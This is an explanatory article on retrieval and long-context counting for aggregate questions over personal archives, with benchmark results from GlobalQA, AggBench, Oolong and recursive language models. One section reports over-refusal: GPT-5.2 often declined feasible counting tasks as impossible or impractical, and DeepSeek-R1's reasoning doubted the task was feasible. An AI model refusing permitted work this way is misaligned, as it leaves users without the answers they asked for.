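# Answering questions over a personal archive: retrieval, synthesis and the reliability of the answers

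## What is an aggregate question over a personal archive?

A personal archive is the collection of records that one person's accounts and devices build up over the years, such as emails, calendar entries, chat messages, notes and files, and often photos, receipts and listening histories. People have long searched these archives, mostly to find a single thing such as a booking reference or an old address. In the last few years, the large AI companies have begun to let their assistants read a user's accounts and reply in sentences, which encourages people to ask harder questions whose answers aren't in any single record. A simple example is "How often did I see my sister last year?" Probably no email gives the number, so a person or program has to find every record of a visit, work out which records describe the same visit, and count the visits.

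An aggregate question is one whose answer depends on many records, such as a count, total, average, ranking or trend. People want to ask such questions. In *Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data*, Christmann and Weikum (2025) had 20 students write questions about their own exported data, and 94% of these matched the structure of questions in a test set built around counting, ranking and combining sources.

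### Look-ups, aggregates and themes

"When is my flight?" is a look-up question because a single record, the airline's confirmation, contains the answer. Once a system has found that record, it has little need for the rest of the archive unless a later email rescheduled the flight.

"How often did I eat with friends last year, and with whom most?" is an aggregate question. The answer depends on every record of such a meal, and a system that has found ten records cannot determine from them how many others exist.

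Answering "What did I worry about last year?" also means drawing on many records, but the answer is a set of themes, and nobody can list the right ones in advance. One careful reader of the same messages might report "money" and "my father's health", while another might group both under "family". A system can still answer badly, by naming a worry that no record supports or by leaving out one that fills a hundred messages. Google's products already invite questions of this kind. The prompts for Personal Intelligence that 9to5Google (2026) listed include "What's a positive pattern that stands out in my life lately?"

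The wording of a question is a poor guide to its type. "When did I last have pizza with both my parents?", one of Christmann and Weikum's examples, is an aggregate question, although it sounds like a look-up because the answer is one date. The system needs all the candidate dinners to rule out a later one. Theme questions can also become aggregate questions once somebody specifies the theme. "In how many messages did I mention money trouble?" has a definite answer, apart from some disagreement over what counts as trouble.

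### An example archive

An invented example archive holds 12,000 records, of which 300, or one in forty, mention a meal with a friend. All 300 fall in the year the question covers. They describe only 200 distinct meals, because some meals left several records, such as an emailed invitation, a calendar entry and a chat message the next morning about the bill. For example, 120 meals could have one record each, 60 could have two and 20 could have three.

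The size is modest but not unrealistic. The invented people in Christmann and Weikum's test set have about 45,000 records each, but about 38,000 of those are songs played. Without the music, fewer than 7,000 remain, and about half of these are calendar entries, emails and social media posts.

### What makes an answer complete

The complete answer to an aggregate question is the set of all entities in the archive that meet the question's conditions. An entity is whatever the question is about, such as a meal, a person, a trip or a purchase. In the example, let A be the set of recorded meals that at least one friend attended. The answer to "How often?" is the size of A, which is 200. The answer to "With whom most?" is the friend f with the largest n(f), where n(f) is the number of meals in A that f attended. An error in A can therefore affect both answers, though not equally.

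The definition concerns entities, so a system must not only find all 300 records but also recognise that they describe 200 meals. It also requires settled conditions, which are rare in ordinary speech. People may disagree about whether coffee and a slice of cake is a meal, or whether a colleague is a friend, and so get different totals even if they count perfectly. Unless a system states how it interpreted the question, the user can't tell whether its number is right.

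The effect of missing one record depends on the type of question. A count of 199 instead of 200 won't mislead anyone. A total is more sensitive, because the one missing invoice may be the large one. The answer to "have I ever" or "when did I last" can depend on a single record, and missing it can turn a yes into a no or move the date by years. Rankings are sensitive when the gap is small. Suppose the archive describes 31 meals with Ana and 30 with Ben, and one of Ana's dinners appears only in a short chat message. If the system misses that message, the two are tied, and a system that gives only one name may well give Ben's. Meals with only one record are common, making up 120 of the 200 in the split above.

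The opposite error is counting the same event twice. Christmann and Weikum give the example of a calendar entry on 11 October and a social media post on 12 October that record a single event. A program that counted records in the example archive would report 300 meals, although the records describe only 200.

### Retrieval, precision and recall

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 had a window of one million tokens, and Venkatachary (2026) wrote in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed it by orders of magnitude. If the 12,000 records in the example archive average 250 tokens each, they total three million tokens.

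So most systems use a retrieval step to choose what the model will read. Usually, a program scores each record by its similarity to the question, based on either shared words or numerical representations of meaning (dense retrieval), and passes on the k highest-scoring records. This is called top-k retrieval, and k stays the same whether five records are relevant or five hundred. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes its answer from the retrieved passages. Google's system goes beyond a single search, since the model can request more information as it works. Venkatachary calls selecting and condensing what goes into the context window "context packing".

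A text's similarity to the question is only a rough guide to its relevance. In one of Christmann and Weikum's examples, the sign that a meal was Italian is a mention of a pizza oven in the body of an email, which a search for the word "Italian" would miss.

Two ratios describe how well a search did:

- Precision is the share of the records it returned that are relevant.
- Recall is the share of all the relevant records that it returned.

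Suppose a search of the example archive returns 250 records, and 225 of them mention a meal with a friend. Precision is 225/250, or 90%. Recall is 225/300, or 75%, because 300 records in the archive mention such a meal. The archive's owner can judge precision by reading the results. Recall is much harder to measure, because in a real archive nobody knows the total number of relevant records without reading, or at least sampling, the records the search didn't return. For a look-up, low recall may do no harm, provided the one right record is among the results. For an aggregate question, Christmann and Weikum want recall near 100%. They argue that a question may draw on hundreds of records and that missing even a fraction of them distorts the result.

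Recall of meals can also differ from recall of records. If the 75 missed records fall at random, the results should include about 75% of the 120 meals with one record, 94% of the 60 with two and 98% of the 20 with three, or roughly 166 of the 200 meals. Repeated records therefore make a count less sensitive to missed records, as long as the system merges the repeats.

The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If a search returns 200 of the 300 relevant records and nothing irrelevant, and the system merges no duplicates, it reports 200 meals, which is the correct total. By the same arithmetic, its records cover only about 153 of the real meals. A user who knew the true total would be reassured, but the ranking of friends drawn from that list could still be wrong.

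### What the records describe and what happened

Even a perfect reading of the archive yields only what the records describe. The records leave out some things that happened in the person's life and include some that didn't.

Some events leave no record. A lunch that two friends arranged in person and paid for in cash won't appear in the archive, so the true number of meals may well exceed 200. The archive may also miss more meals with a neighbour who knocks on the door than with a friend who plans every dinner by email.

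Some records describe events that never took place or that meant something else. Venkatachary lists among the known problems of Google's system the assumption that a record of a transaction equals a completed action. The model may infer from a confirmation email that the user attended an event, and miss the later cancellation. It may also infer from a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets that the user likes the music, when the tickets were a present for a brother. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, adds the example of a parent who doesn't love golf but appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course because their son plays.

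Better retrieval can fix only some of these errors. If the archive records the cancellation, a system that reads everything can get the answer right, and a wrong answer is an error of retrieval or reading. But when someone cancelled the dinner only by telephone, the archive still describes a dinner, and more searching won't find the cancellation. Venkatachary warns that a summary of last month's activities may rest on information about only a fraction of them. The rest may be missing because the system didn't find the records or because they never existed, and the two look alike to the user.

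So the 200 in the example is the right answer to "how many meals with friends do my records describe?" It is evidence, possibly good evidence, of how often the person ate with friends.

### Products at the end of 2026

The largest AI companies all now offer tools that attempt these questions, some of them slow and thorough by design. According to Google's *Gemini Deep Research can now connect to your Gmail, Docs, Drive* (2025), the company's Deep Research tool gained access to a user's Gmail, Drive and Chat in November 2025. The tool makes a step-by-step plan, consults many sources and writes a report. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a similar tool that can draw on uploaded files, the web and supported connected apps such as Google Drive. Anthropic's Research tool runs a series of searches that build on one another.

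Other products answer within ordinary chat. Google launched Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in January 2026, as a beta for paying subscribers in the United States. It has since reached AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, where it can read Gmail, Calendar and Photos. *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Google began adding Wallet on 23 November, with Drive and the Gemini app to follow within weeks. Apple (2026) announced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, in June and released it as a beta in September. It answers from messages, emails and photos, but Apple's examples are all look-ups: a restaurant that a friend recommended, a hotel confirmation number, and the pictures from a recent trip. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. OpenAI notes that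 an ordinary connection does not automatically create a personal synced index, which is a searchable copy of the account held by OpenAI.

The makers are fairly frank about accuracy, in general terms. Woodward writes that Google tested Personal Intelligence extensively but has not eliminated mistakes. Apple tells users that the quality of Siri AI's output may vary and that they should always check it. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns that the model can sound confident when it is wrong, for example when it answers ambiguous or complex questions. Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* promises "thorough answers" from Research, but the company's support article *Use Google Workspace connectors* cautions that performance may vary for large mailboxes. The support article also assures users that Claude retrieves the minimum information needed. This is a sensible privacy rule,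 and it doesn't make a look-up less accurate. But the question about friends requires at least one record for each of 200 meals, and a system that retrieves fewer to protect privacy will undercount.

None of the four companies attaches an error rate to these statements for any kind of question. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead help users trace answers to their sources. Claude's answers link to the emails it used, OpenAI's research reports carry citations, and Gemini tries to show or explain which of the user's data it drew on. A user can check precision by opening a cited email to see whether it really describes a dinner with Ana, but the citations don't show which dinners the search missed.

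## Why does ordinary retrieval miss most of the evidence?

When a user asks a standard RAG system how often they ate with friends last year, the system usually answers from a few dozen records at most, because its designers set that limit in advance. In the example archive, a system that returns 40 records leaves out at least 260 of the 300 that mention a meal with a friend. This loss is the easiest to see, but the system also loses records at earlier steps, and raising the limit doesn't recover all of them.

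### From the archive to the answer

A system can only find records in the accounts it can access. An assistant connected only to Gmail and Google Calendar cannot find the WhatsApp message in which two friends settled the bill. In the example archive, 120 of the 200 meals have only one record each, so the count can miss meals if even one account is not connected.

The system next splits long records into passages, often of about 512 tokens. Most emails and calendar entries are short enough to stay whole, but a year of group chat isn't, so one passage may contain "same place at eight?" and another the names of the people who came. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of splitting résumés in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*. In one set of runs, their system scored 7.27 out of 100 when it retrieved whole résumés and 0.40 when it retrieved 512-token passages.

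An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that represents the passage's meaning. Every embedding model has an input limit, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) warns that text beyond the limit is cut without notice before the model computes the vector. With a limit of 512 tokens, the vector of a long email reflects only its first few hundred words, so a mention of dinner in the last paragraph doesn't affect the vector.

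The system also turns the question into a vector, then scores each passage by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A newsletter with recipes for "dinner with friends" may well outscore a chat message that reads "thanks for last night, I owe you £20". This problem gets worse as an archive grows. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mixed about a million web passages into a small scientific collection, and recall in the top ten results dropped by roughly 20%.

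The system then cuts the results to k records, so if R records are relevant, recall can't exceed k/R. With k = 40 and R = 300, the maximum is 13%, which requires all 40 records to be relevant. If ten of them are irrelevant, such as recipe newsletters and restaurant adverts, recall is 10%.

Finally, the language model writes an answer from the records it received. It may miscount them, but even perfect counting wouldn't help much, because forty relevant records drawn at random would describe only about 38 of the 200 meals.

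### What a single vector can retrieve

Some of the loss at the scoring step has a mathematical basis. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked which groups of documents a system can return at all when it stores one vector per document.

Suppose each email's vector has only two numbers and places the email on a circle, and the system returns the two emails nearest to the question's point. If four emails, A, B, C and D, lie around the circle in that order, a question can retrieve any two neighbours. No question can retrieve A and C, because B or D is always closer than one of them. If A and C are the only two emails about Ana, the system cannot return exactly those two, however the user words the question. Moving the emails only changes which pairs cannot be retrieved together. Adding a third number to each vector makes every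 pair of the four emails retrievable, since four points can sit on a sphere with every pair adjacent. With a fifth email, no arrangement on the sphere makes all ten pairs retrievable.

Weller and colleagues proved a general version. Let an archive contain n documents, let each vector have d numbers (its dimension), and suppose that for every possible group of k documents some question scores all k above all the others, with a gap of at least 2γ. Then

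d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of size k. Each group needs its own question vector, any two of these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and a sphere in d dimensions has room for only so many. The gap is essential to the result. If any gap will do, however tiny, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but Weller and colleagues note that this construction generally needs infinite precision.

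For the example archive, with n = 12,000, k = 300 and γ = 0.1 (the value that Weller and colleagues use as an illustration), the formula requires at least 584 dimensions. Common embedding models have between 768 and 4,096, which satisfies this bound. But Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that the largest possible γ shrinks as k grows, to about 1/(2√k), no matter how many dimensions the vectors have. For k = 300 that is about 0.03, so a γ of 0.1 is impossible. A system that could return any set of 300 records would have to separate them from the rest by very small differences in score.

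These are worst cases, since nobody will ask about every possible group of 300 records. To see whether real models struggle with ordinary questions, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 invented profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes X?", each with exactly two correct profiles. The single-vector models of 2025 struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results. BM25, a much older method that scores shared words, was almost perfect, but its score fell by nearly 90% on a small version of the test that replaced the liked things with synonyms. On the small version without synonyms, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. The single-vector models that *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) compares on the same 46 profiles found between 19%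 and 54% of the correct ones in their top two results.

Researchers disagree about why the models fail on LIMIT. S and colleagues point out that five dimensions are enough to represent LIMIT's pairs, so the number of dimensions in the models can't explain the failure. They think the unusual text matters more, since few real documents are long lists of unrelated things someone likes. When they trained a model on similar lists, its recall in the top ten rose from about 1% to about 40%. Weller and colleagues had tried much the same training with another model, and its recall never rose above 2.8%.

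In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separated the possible causes by keeping the document vectors fixed and computing, for each question, a vector optimized to retrieve as many relevant documents as possible. These optimized vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all of the 20 datasets. The question vectors produced by embedding models rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%, and returning up to 100 documents didn't close the gap. The main difficulty in these tests is therefore turning the question into a good vector. The exception was a dataset whose typical question has 529 relevant documents, where even the optimized vectors did worse. The example archive's 300 relevant records are closer to that case than to LIMIT's two.

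Retrieval is also harder when a question combines conditions. "Meals with Ana, Ben or Carla, at a restaurant or at home" requires one of several names and one of several places. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some families of such questions, the dimension that single vectors need grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Multi-vector systems, which store a vector for each word or word fragment, avoid this growth. They also scored about twice as high as single-vector systems in a shopping test with 50,000 products, after both had been trained on the task. However, the extra vectors take more storage, and an archive's owner rarely gets to choose which kind of system to use.

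### GlobalQA: counting and ranking over résumés

LIMIT tests only whether a system finds two profiles. Luo and colleagues built GlobalQA, a test with about 13,000 questions over more than 2,000 real résumés. Its questions require counts, extremes, sorted lists or top-k lists. For example, one question is which profession has the highest average years of experience.

Reading 2,000 résumés by hand for each question would have been impractical, so Luo and colleagues generated the answers before the questions. A program assembled a random procedure of two to five steps, such as searching for résumés on two topics, keeping those that match both, and counting them. The program then ran the procedure, while the language model DeepSeek-V3 went through the whole collection to confirm the matches and add any that the search had missed. Finally, the program turned the procedure into a question in ordinary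 English. This method guarantees that the question and answer fit together, but the ground truth omits any match that DeepSeek-V3 failed to recognise.

Luo and colleagues dropped every question that needed more than 50 résumés, to control the difficulty and keep the answers reliable. That is reasonable for a test whose answers nobody can check by hand, but it means GlobalQA has no question as broad as the one about meals with friends. More than half of its questions need 20 résumés or fewer.

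The scores are still very low. With Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, the best existing method was standard RAG, which scored 1.51 out of 100. GlobalRAG, the system that Luo and colleagues propose, averaged 6.63 with the same model, ranging from 14.65 on sorting to 0.01 on counting. It retrieves whole résumés, uses a smaller model to remove irrelevant ones, and uses ordinary program code to count and sort. Another method, FLARE, scored 2.33 on counting although it retrieved practically none of the right résumés, so its few correct counts were probably lucky guesses.

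These scores are token-level F1, which measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). This works tolerably for names but badly for numbers. When the true count is 200, the answers "199" and "12" both score zero. F1 also ignores word order, so a sorted list with the right names in reverse order gets a perfect score.

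A separate F1 score for the retrieved résumés measures the search more directly. Standard RAG scored 8.09 out of 100 and GlobalRAG 12.01, each with a list of 20 résumés. For a question with 20 relevant résumés, a score of 8 means the system found fewer than two of them. The limit of 20 can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the best possible list of 20 would score at least 40 on any question with 5 to 50 relevant résumés.

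### AggBench: finding everything

*Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores the evidence and the final count separately, which makes it easier to see where an answer went wrong. Its test, AggBench, has 362 questions about 45 research papers. Each question requires a system to find every match, such as "How many documents mention Transformer?" A language model first judged every passage against every question. People then checked the passages that the model had not ruled out and revised about 10% of its labels. They may never have seen passages that the model wrongly ruled out, so the ground truth could also be missing evidence.

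Zhu and colleagues then added unrelated papers until only about 1% of the 16,294 passages were relevant. Relevant records are slightly more common in the example archive, at one in forty.

Their own method, DFA (disambiguation, filtering, aggregation), first checks the question for ambiguity. In one of their examples, "stores opened near HQ recently" could mean 8 stores or 47, depending on what counts as near and recent, so DFA requests clarification before it searches. It then starts with all the passages, instead of only the few that score best as in top-k retrieval, and narrows them down in rounds. In each round, the model chooses a filter, such as an exact or approximate word match, and the system saves the remaining passages as a snapshot.

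DFA also keeps the passages it discards, and the model examines them along with the ones that passed the filter. If the filter was too strict, the system returns to an earlier snapshot and tries a different filter. When asked how many papers apply to the legal domain, DFA filtered on words such as "legal" and "law", then loosened and tightened the match until it had all the evidence. Ordinary RAG missed a passage because its wording differed too much from the question's. Finally, the model reads the remaining passages in batches, decides which entities qualify and merges duplicates.

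The table gives Zhu and colleagues' main results for the enlarged collection. The last column shows how far a system's count is from the true count, on average.

| Method | Language model | Evidence found | Average error in count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | GPT-4o mini (2024) | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| HippoRAG, which searches a graph of entities | GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 2.4 |
| RAT, which searches at each reasoning step | GPT-4o mini | 1.8% | 2.7 |
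| DeepNote, which rewrites its searches | GPT-4o mini | 3.1% | 10.8 |
| Several cooperating agents | GPT-4o mini | 4.4% | 5.5 |
| DFA | GPT-4o mini | 21.1% | 3.2 |
| DFA | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 37.8% | 4.0 |
| DFA | Qwen3-32B (2025) | 48.2% | 5.1 |
| DFA | Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 49.0% | 2.9 |

DFA found far more of the evidence than competing methods did, and it found more still with stronger models, but even the best run missed half. On the original 45 papers, without the unrelated ones, DFA with GPT-4o mini found 62%. Inspecting discarded passages helped, since recall fell from 63% to 55% when Zhu and colleagues removed that step.

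The count column is a poor guide to how well a system searched. Ordinary RAG found less than 1% of the evidence, yet on average it came closer to the true count than DFA did with the same model. More than half of the 362 questions have a true answer of five or less, so a guess of three is often off by no more than two. In the example archive, the same guess would be off by 197.

### Larger k, more searches and better wording

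A larger k retrieves more of the evidence, but it can make answers less accurate unless something checks each result. In Zhu and colleagues' test on the 45 papers, raising k from 5 to 20 increased ordinary RAG's recall from 4% to 9%, but the average error relative to the true count rose from 0.46 to 1.04. At k = 50 it was 1.86. The extra passages were mostly irrelevant, and the model apparently counted some things in them by mistake. Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect in IRCoT, a method that alternates reasoning with searching. It did best with 10 résumés per search, and worse with 30 than with 5. GlobalRAG kept improving up to 30, the most they tried, probably because it filters out irrelevant résumés before it counts.

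Even a large k doesn't guarantee completeness. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test in which systems had to find software tools that match a request. One retriever's top ten results included the right tool for 67% of requests that needed a single tool, but included all the right tools for only 30% of requests that needed two or more. Searching a personal archive is a different task, but there too, each additional target is another chance to miss one.

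In the example archive, the lowest-ranked relevant record might be 6,000th if it is a message that mentions neither food nor a friend's name. To include it, the system would have to return half the archive, or about 1.5 million tokens, which saves little over reading everything.

Rewriting the question is more promising in principle. A system can replace one broad search with many narrow ones, such as "dinner with Ana", "lunch with Ana" and "dinner with Ben". Each search has only one or two conditions, which suits single vectors better, and returns its own k records. With 15 friends and k = 40, the maximum number of records rises from 40 to 600. But the system has to know who the friends are, and a message like "same place at eight?" still matches none of the searches. Rewriting also did little for DeepNote, which found 3% of the evidence in AggBench, although that result comes from a small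 2024 model.

Current agents, which choose their own searches and run as many as they like, do much better but don't solve the problem. In *MExAS* (November 2026), agents are given 100 pairs of a question and a document collection and must find every relevant document. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, reached an F1 of 64.4%. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, relied on fixed text patterns and had low recall. Scores were 30 points lower for finding the relevant documents in a collection than for judging whether a document is relevant. Models can usually recognise the right documents when they read them, so much of the remaining loss comes from documents they never open.

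It therefore matters when a system stops searching. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis of the legal question, RAT stopped once it had part of the evidence, which would have been sensible for a look-up. A system could instead return every record above some similarity score, but the scores of relevant and irrelevant records overlap, so with any threshold it would either miss some relevant records or include many irrelevant ones.

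A better rule is to keep searching until several differently worded searches in a row find nothing new. In the example archive, this would keep a system from stopping at its first 40 records. The system can still stop too early, because its searches can all miss the same records. Twenty searches for words about food will stop finding new records without ever finding the message about the £20. To find such records, a system has to look at some of the records its searches left out, as DFA does with its discarded passages. If it picks them at random, it can also estimate how many relevant records are still missing.

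## Can a model read everything and count?

A system can skip the search and give the language model the whole archive along with the question, so that no relevant record is lost in retrieval. The input then includes even the message that reads "same place at eight?". Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on the small version of LIMIT this way, but that version has only 46 short profiles. A year of somebody's records is much longer, and a count may depend on hundreds of them.

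### Does the archive fit?

Some current models can read a very long novel at once. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens. That fits in the context windows of Gemini 3.8 Flash (1 million tokens) and GPT-5.6 Sol (1.05 million), but not Claude Opus 4.5 (200,000).

The example archive has three million tokens, too many for any of these windows. But the question about friends covers only one year, and ordinary program code can select records by date without judging their relevance. If 2,400 of the 12,000 records date from that year, they come to about 600,000 tokens, which fits into either of the two larger windows. Selecting by date doesn't help with "Have I ever" questions, because they cover the whole archive.

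Long contexts are also expensive. Belcak and colleagues ran three open models and found that each output token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. They doubt that models need long contexts at all, because a model can read in pieces and keep replacing what it has read with a summary. On the tasks they tried, this lost little or no accuracy. It works when most of the text doesn't matter, but if the task is to count meals, a summary that leaves out one lunch gives the wrong total.

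### One fact or every line

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. A longer text adds irrelevant material, but the answer still depends only on that sentence. The answer to an aggregate question usually depends on more lines as the text grows. The model has to assess each line, keep track of the results and combine them, and one mistake can change the total.

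Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tested GPT-5.4 (2026) on both kinds of task. On RULER, where eight of the 13 tasks ask for hidden facts, the model scored 95% with both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens of text. On Oolong-synth, which asks for counts and comparisons, its score fell from 72% to 48% over the same range. Each Oolong-synth score comes from only 30 questions, but the scores at the lengths in between also fall fairly steadily.

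Models can miscount even when the text is short. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B (2025), an open model, on a log of 150 actions by an AI agent. The model could see the whole log, but when asked how often each type of action occurred, it miscounted five of the eight types. In a larger test with fully visible logs, counting by reading was correct for every log with about 14 events to count, but for only 80% of logs with about 53.

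### Oolong

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability on both synthetic and real data, but neither includes personal archives.

The synthetic half, Oolong-synth, strings together short texts from existing collections, such as text messages that are either spam or genuine, news headlines on various topics, and film reviews that are positive or negative. Each text carries a date and a user number but not its label, so the model has to work out the labels for itself. It then has to answer one of three types of question:

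- Counting questions ask, for example, which label is most common, or how many texts have a given label.
- User questions add a condition on the user, such as which user has the most spam messages.
- Timeline questions add dates, such as the month in which one label first outnumbered another.

The question about friends has much the same structure, since it requires judging each record, counting, and then ranking people. Inputs range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. A text message averages 57 tokens, including its date and user number, so a 128,000-token input holds about 2,100 messages.

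The real half, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. Fans had recorded the dice rolls and spells by hand, and their records supply the correct answers. The questions include how often a character rolled the dice and which spell was most common. An input contains between 1 and 24 episodes, or 55,000 to 1.3 million tokens. The fans' statistics are public, so Bertsch and colleagues checked whether models had memorised them. Without the transcripts, three models got at most 6 of 100 questions right.

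The talk in these transcripts is as untidy as a group chat. In one exchange, a player rolls, learns that he has lost an advantage he expected to have, takes the move back and rolls again. The correct count is one roll. A system that counts meals faces the same problem when friends move a dinner from Friday to Saturday.

When the answer is a label, date, user or comparison, it scores one for an exact match and zero otherwise. Numbers earn partial credit:

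score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|,

where y is the true number and ŷ is the model's answer. An error of one scores 0.75, an error of two scores 0.56, and an error of ten scores 0.06. The rule ignores the size of the true number. If the true count is 200 meals, an answer of 190 scores 0.06, although it would satisfy most people who wanted a rough idea of their social life. A low score on large counts can therefore hide answers that are close enough to be useful.

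The table gives scores out of 100 for seven models released in 2025, at the shortest and longest inputs in Bertsch and colleagues' main results.

| Model | Synthetic, 8K tokens | Synthetic, 128K | Real, 55K | Real, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 62 | 65 | 54 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 46 | 59 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 48 | 51 | 27 |
| o3 | 87 | 37 | 51 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 25 | 60 | 47 |
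| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 23 | 46 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14 | 12 | 48 | 21 |

At 128,000 tokens, every model tested except Gemini 3 Pro scored below 50 on the synthetic half. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by nearly 30 points between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, although the longer input fills only about an eighth of its context window. Timeline questions were the hardest for all the models.

### Labelling and adding up

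A model can get a total wrong by misjudging individual items or by combining correct judgements badly. To separate these two causes, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models the same texts with the correct label printed beside each one. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points, and the gain didn't consistently increase with input length. So most of the difficulty is in picking out the right lines and adding them up.

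Labelling can be harder in a personal archive, where a model might have to judge whether "thanks for last night" refers to a meal with a friend. Bertsch and colleagues chose texts that people can label easily, and removed the few that two weaker models both got wrong.

Small error rates can also inflate the count when irrelevant records outnumber relevant ones. Suppose a model misjudges 1% of the 2,400 records from that year. It misses 3 of the 300 relevant records and wrongly accepts 21 of the 2,100 others, so it counts 318 records instead of 300.

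### Models that give no answer

Some of the low scores in the table come from runs that ended without an answer. A reasoning model writes out its working before answering, up to a maximum length. On the synthetic half, DeepSeek-R1 tended to label the texts one after another, and it gave no answer in 56% of 2,400 sampled runs. In about a quarter of the runs, its working included doubts about whether the task was feasible.

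Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the real half. On the synthetic half, it ran out of reasoning budget on 64% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, although the text filled only a quarter of its context window. Gemini 3 Pro ran out on 45% at that length but on only 12% at 512,000 tokens, and Bertsch and colleagues could not explain the drop.

Labelling every item is a sensible way to count, but it takes a lot of output. A model that writes only 20 tokens about each of 2,400 records will write 48,000 tokens. Allowing more reasoning doesn't necessarily help. GPT-5-nano did better at high than at low reasoning effort on short inputs, but the difference almost vanished on inputs longer than 64,000 tokens.

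Reasoning can make a model less accurate when its output limit is tight. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on counting the relevant records in texts of up to 100,000 tokens. At that length, with just one record to find, the model was right in 22 of 30 runs when it answered directly and in 14 of 30 when it reasoned first. Twelve of the reasoning runs hit the output limit of 4,096 tokens, and nine of those contained repeated phrases.

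GPT-5.2 often refused to answer, describing the task as impossible or impractical. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and GPT-5.2 only 32%. GPT-5.2 was right on 53% of the questions it attempted, compared with 45% for GPT-5, but across all the questions GPT-5 answered about 37% correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. Oolong gives no credit for a refusal or for a wrong label. For the owner of an archive, a refusal is much better than a wrong answer, because they can see that the model refused and try another method, but they can't tell a wrong answer from a right one by looking at it.

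### Searching the transcripts instead

Although models read long texts badly, searching for the relevant parts first worked even worse on Oolong-real. Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a tool that searched the transcripts for passages sharing words with its query, let it run code, and allowed it up to five steps. With one episode, this agent scored roughly 43 out of 100, 16 points lower than GPT-5 reading the transcript directly. With two episodes, it scored roughly 28, which was 18 points lower.

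The agent was simple, and research agents take many more steps. But a model that reads everything at least has a chance of counting dice rolls that people don't announce in predictable words.

### Recursive language models

Bertsch and colleagues point out that a program could in theory solve the synthetic half by calling a model on each text and adding up the labels itself. They chose not to test models this way because ordinary users rarely divide up their questions. In a recursive language model (RLM), the model writes the program that does the dividing. The method of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, works as follows:

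1. The system stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session. At first the model sees only a short description of the text, such as its length and opening words, with instructions for reaching the rest.
2. The model writes code that prints a few samples, to find out how the text is laid out.
3. It then writes a loop that cuts the text into slices and calls a language model on each slice, with an instruction such as "list the meals with friends in these records".
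4. The code stores the replies in new variables. Only a short extract of anything it prints goes back to the main model, so the main model's context stays small.
5. More code combines the replies. The model can inspect the result and repeat earlier steps, and the process ends when it stores an answer in a variable reserved for that purpose.

For the example archive, the loop might cut the 12,000 records into 240 slices of 50, each about 12,500 tokens. The model that reads a slice judges only 50 records, and code counts the results. The calls can also nest, so a model can divide its slice further.

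Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, for the slices. They used 50 Oolong questions on one of the synthetic collections, with 131,000 tokens. They also wrote 20 questions for a pairwise version with 32,000 tokens, where each answer is a list that depends on nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 and the average cost per question.

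| Method | Oolong | Cost | Pairwise version | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading directly | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| RLM without calls on slices | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| RLM with two levels | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| RLM with three levels | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

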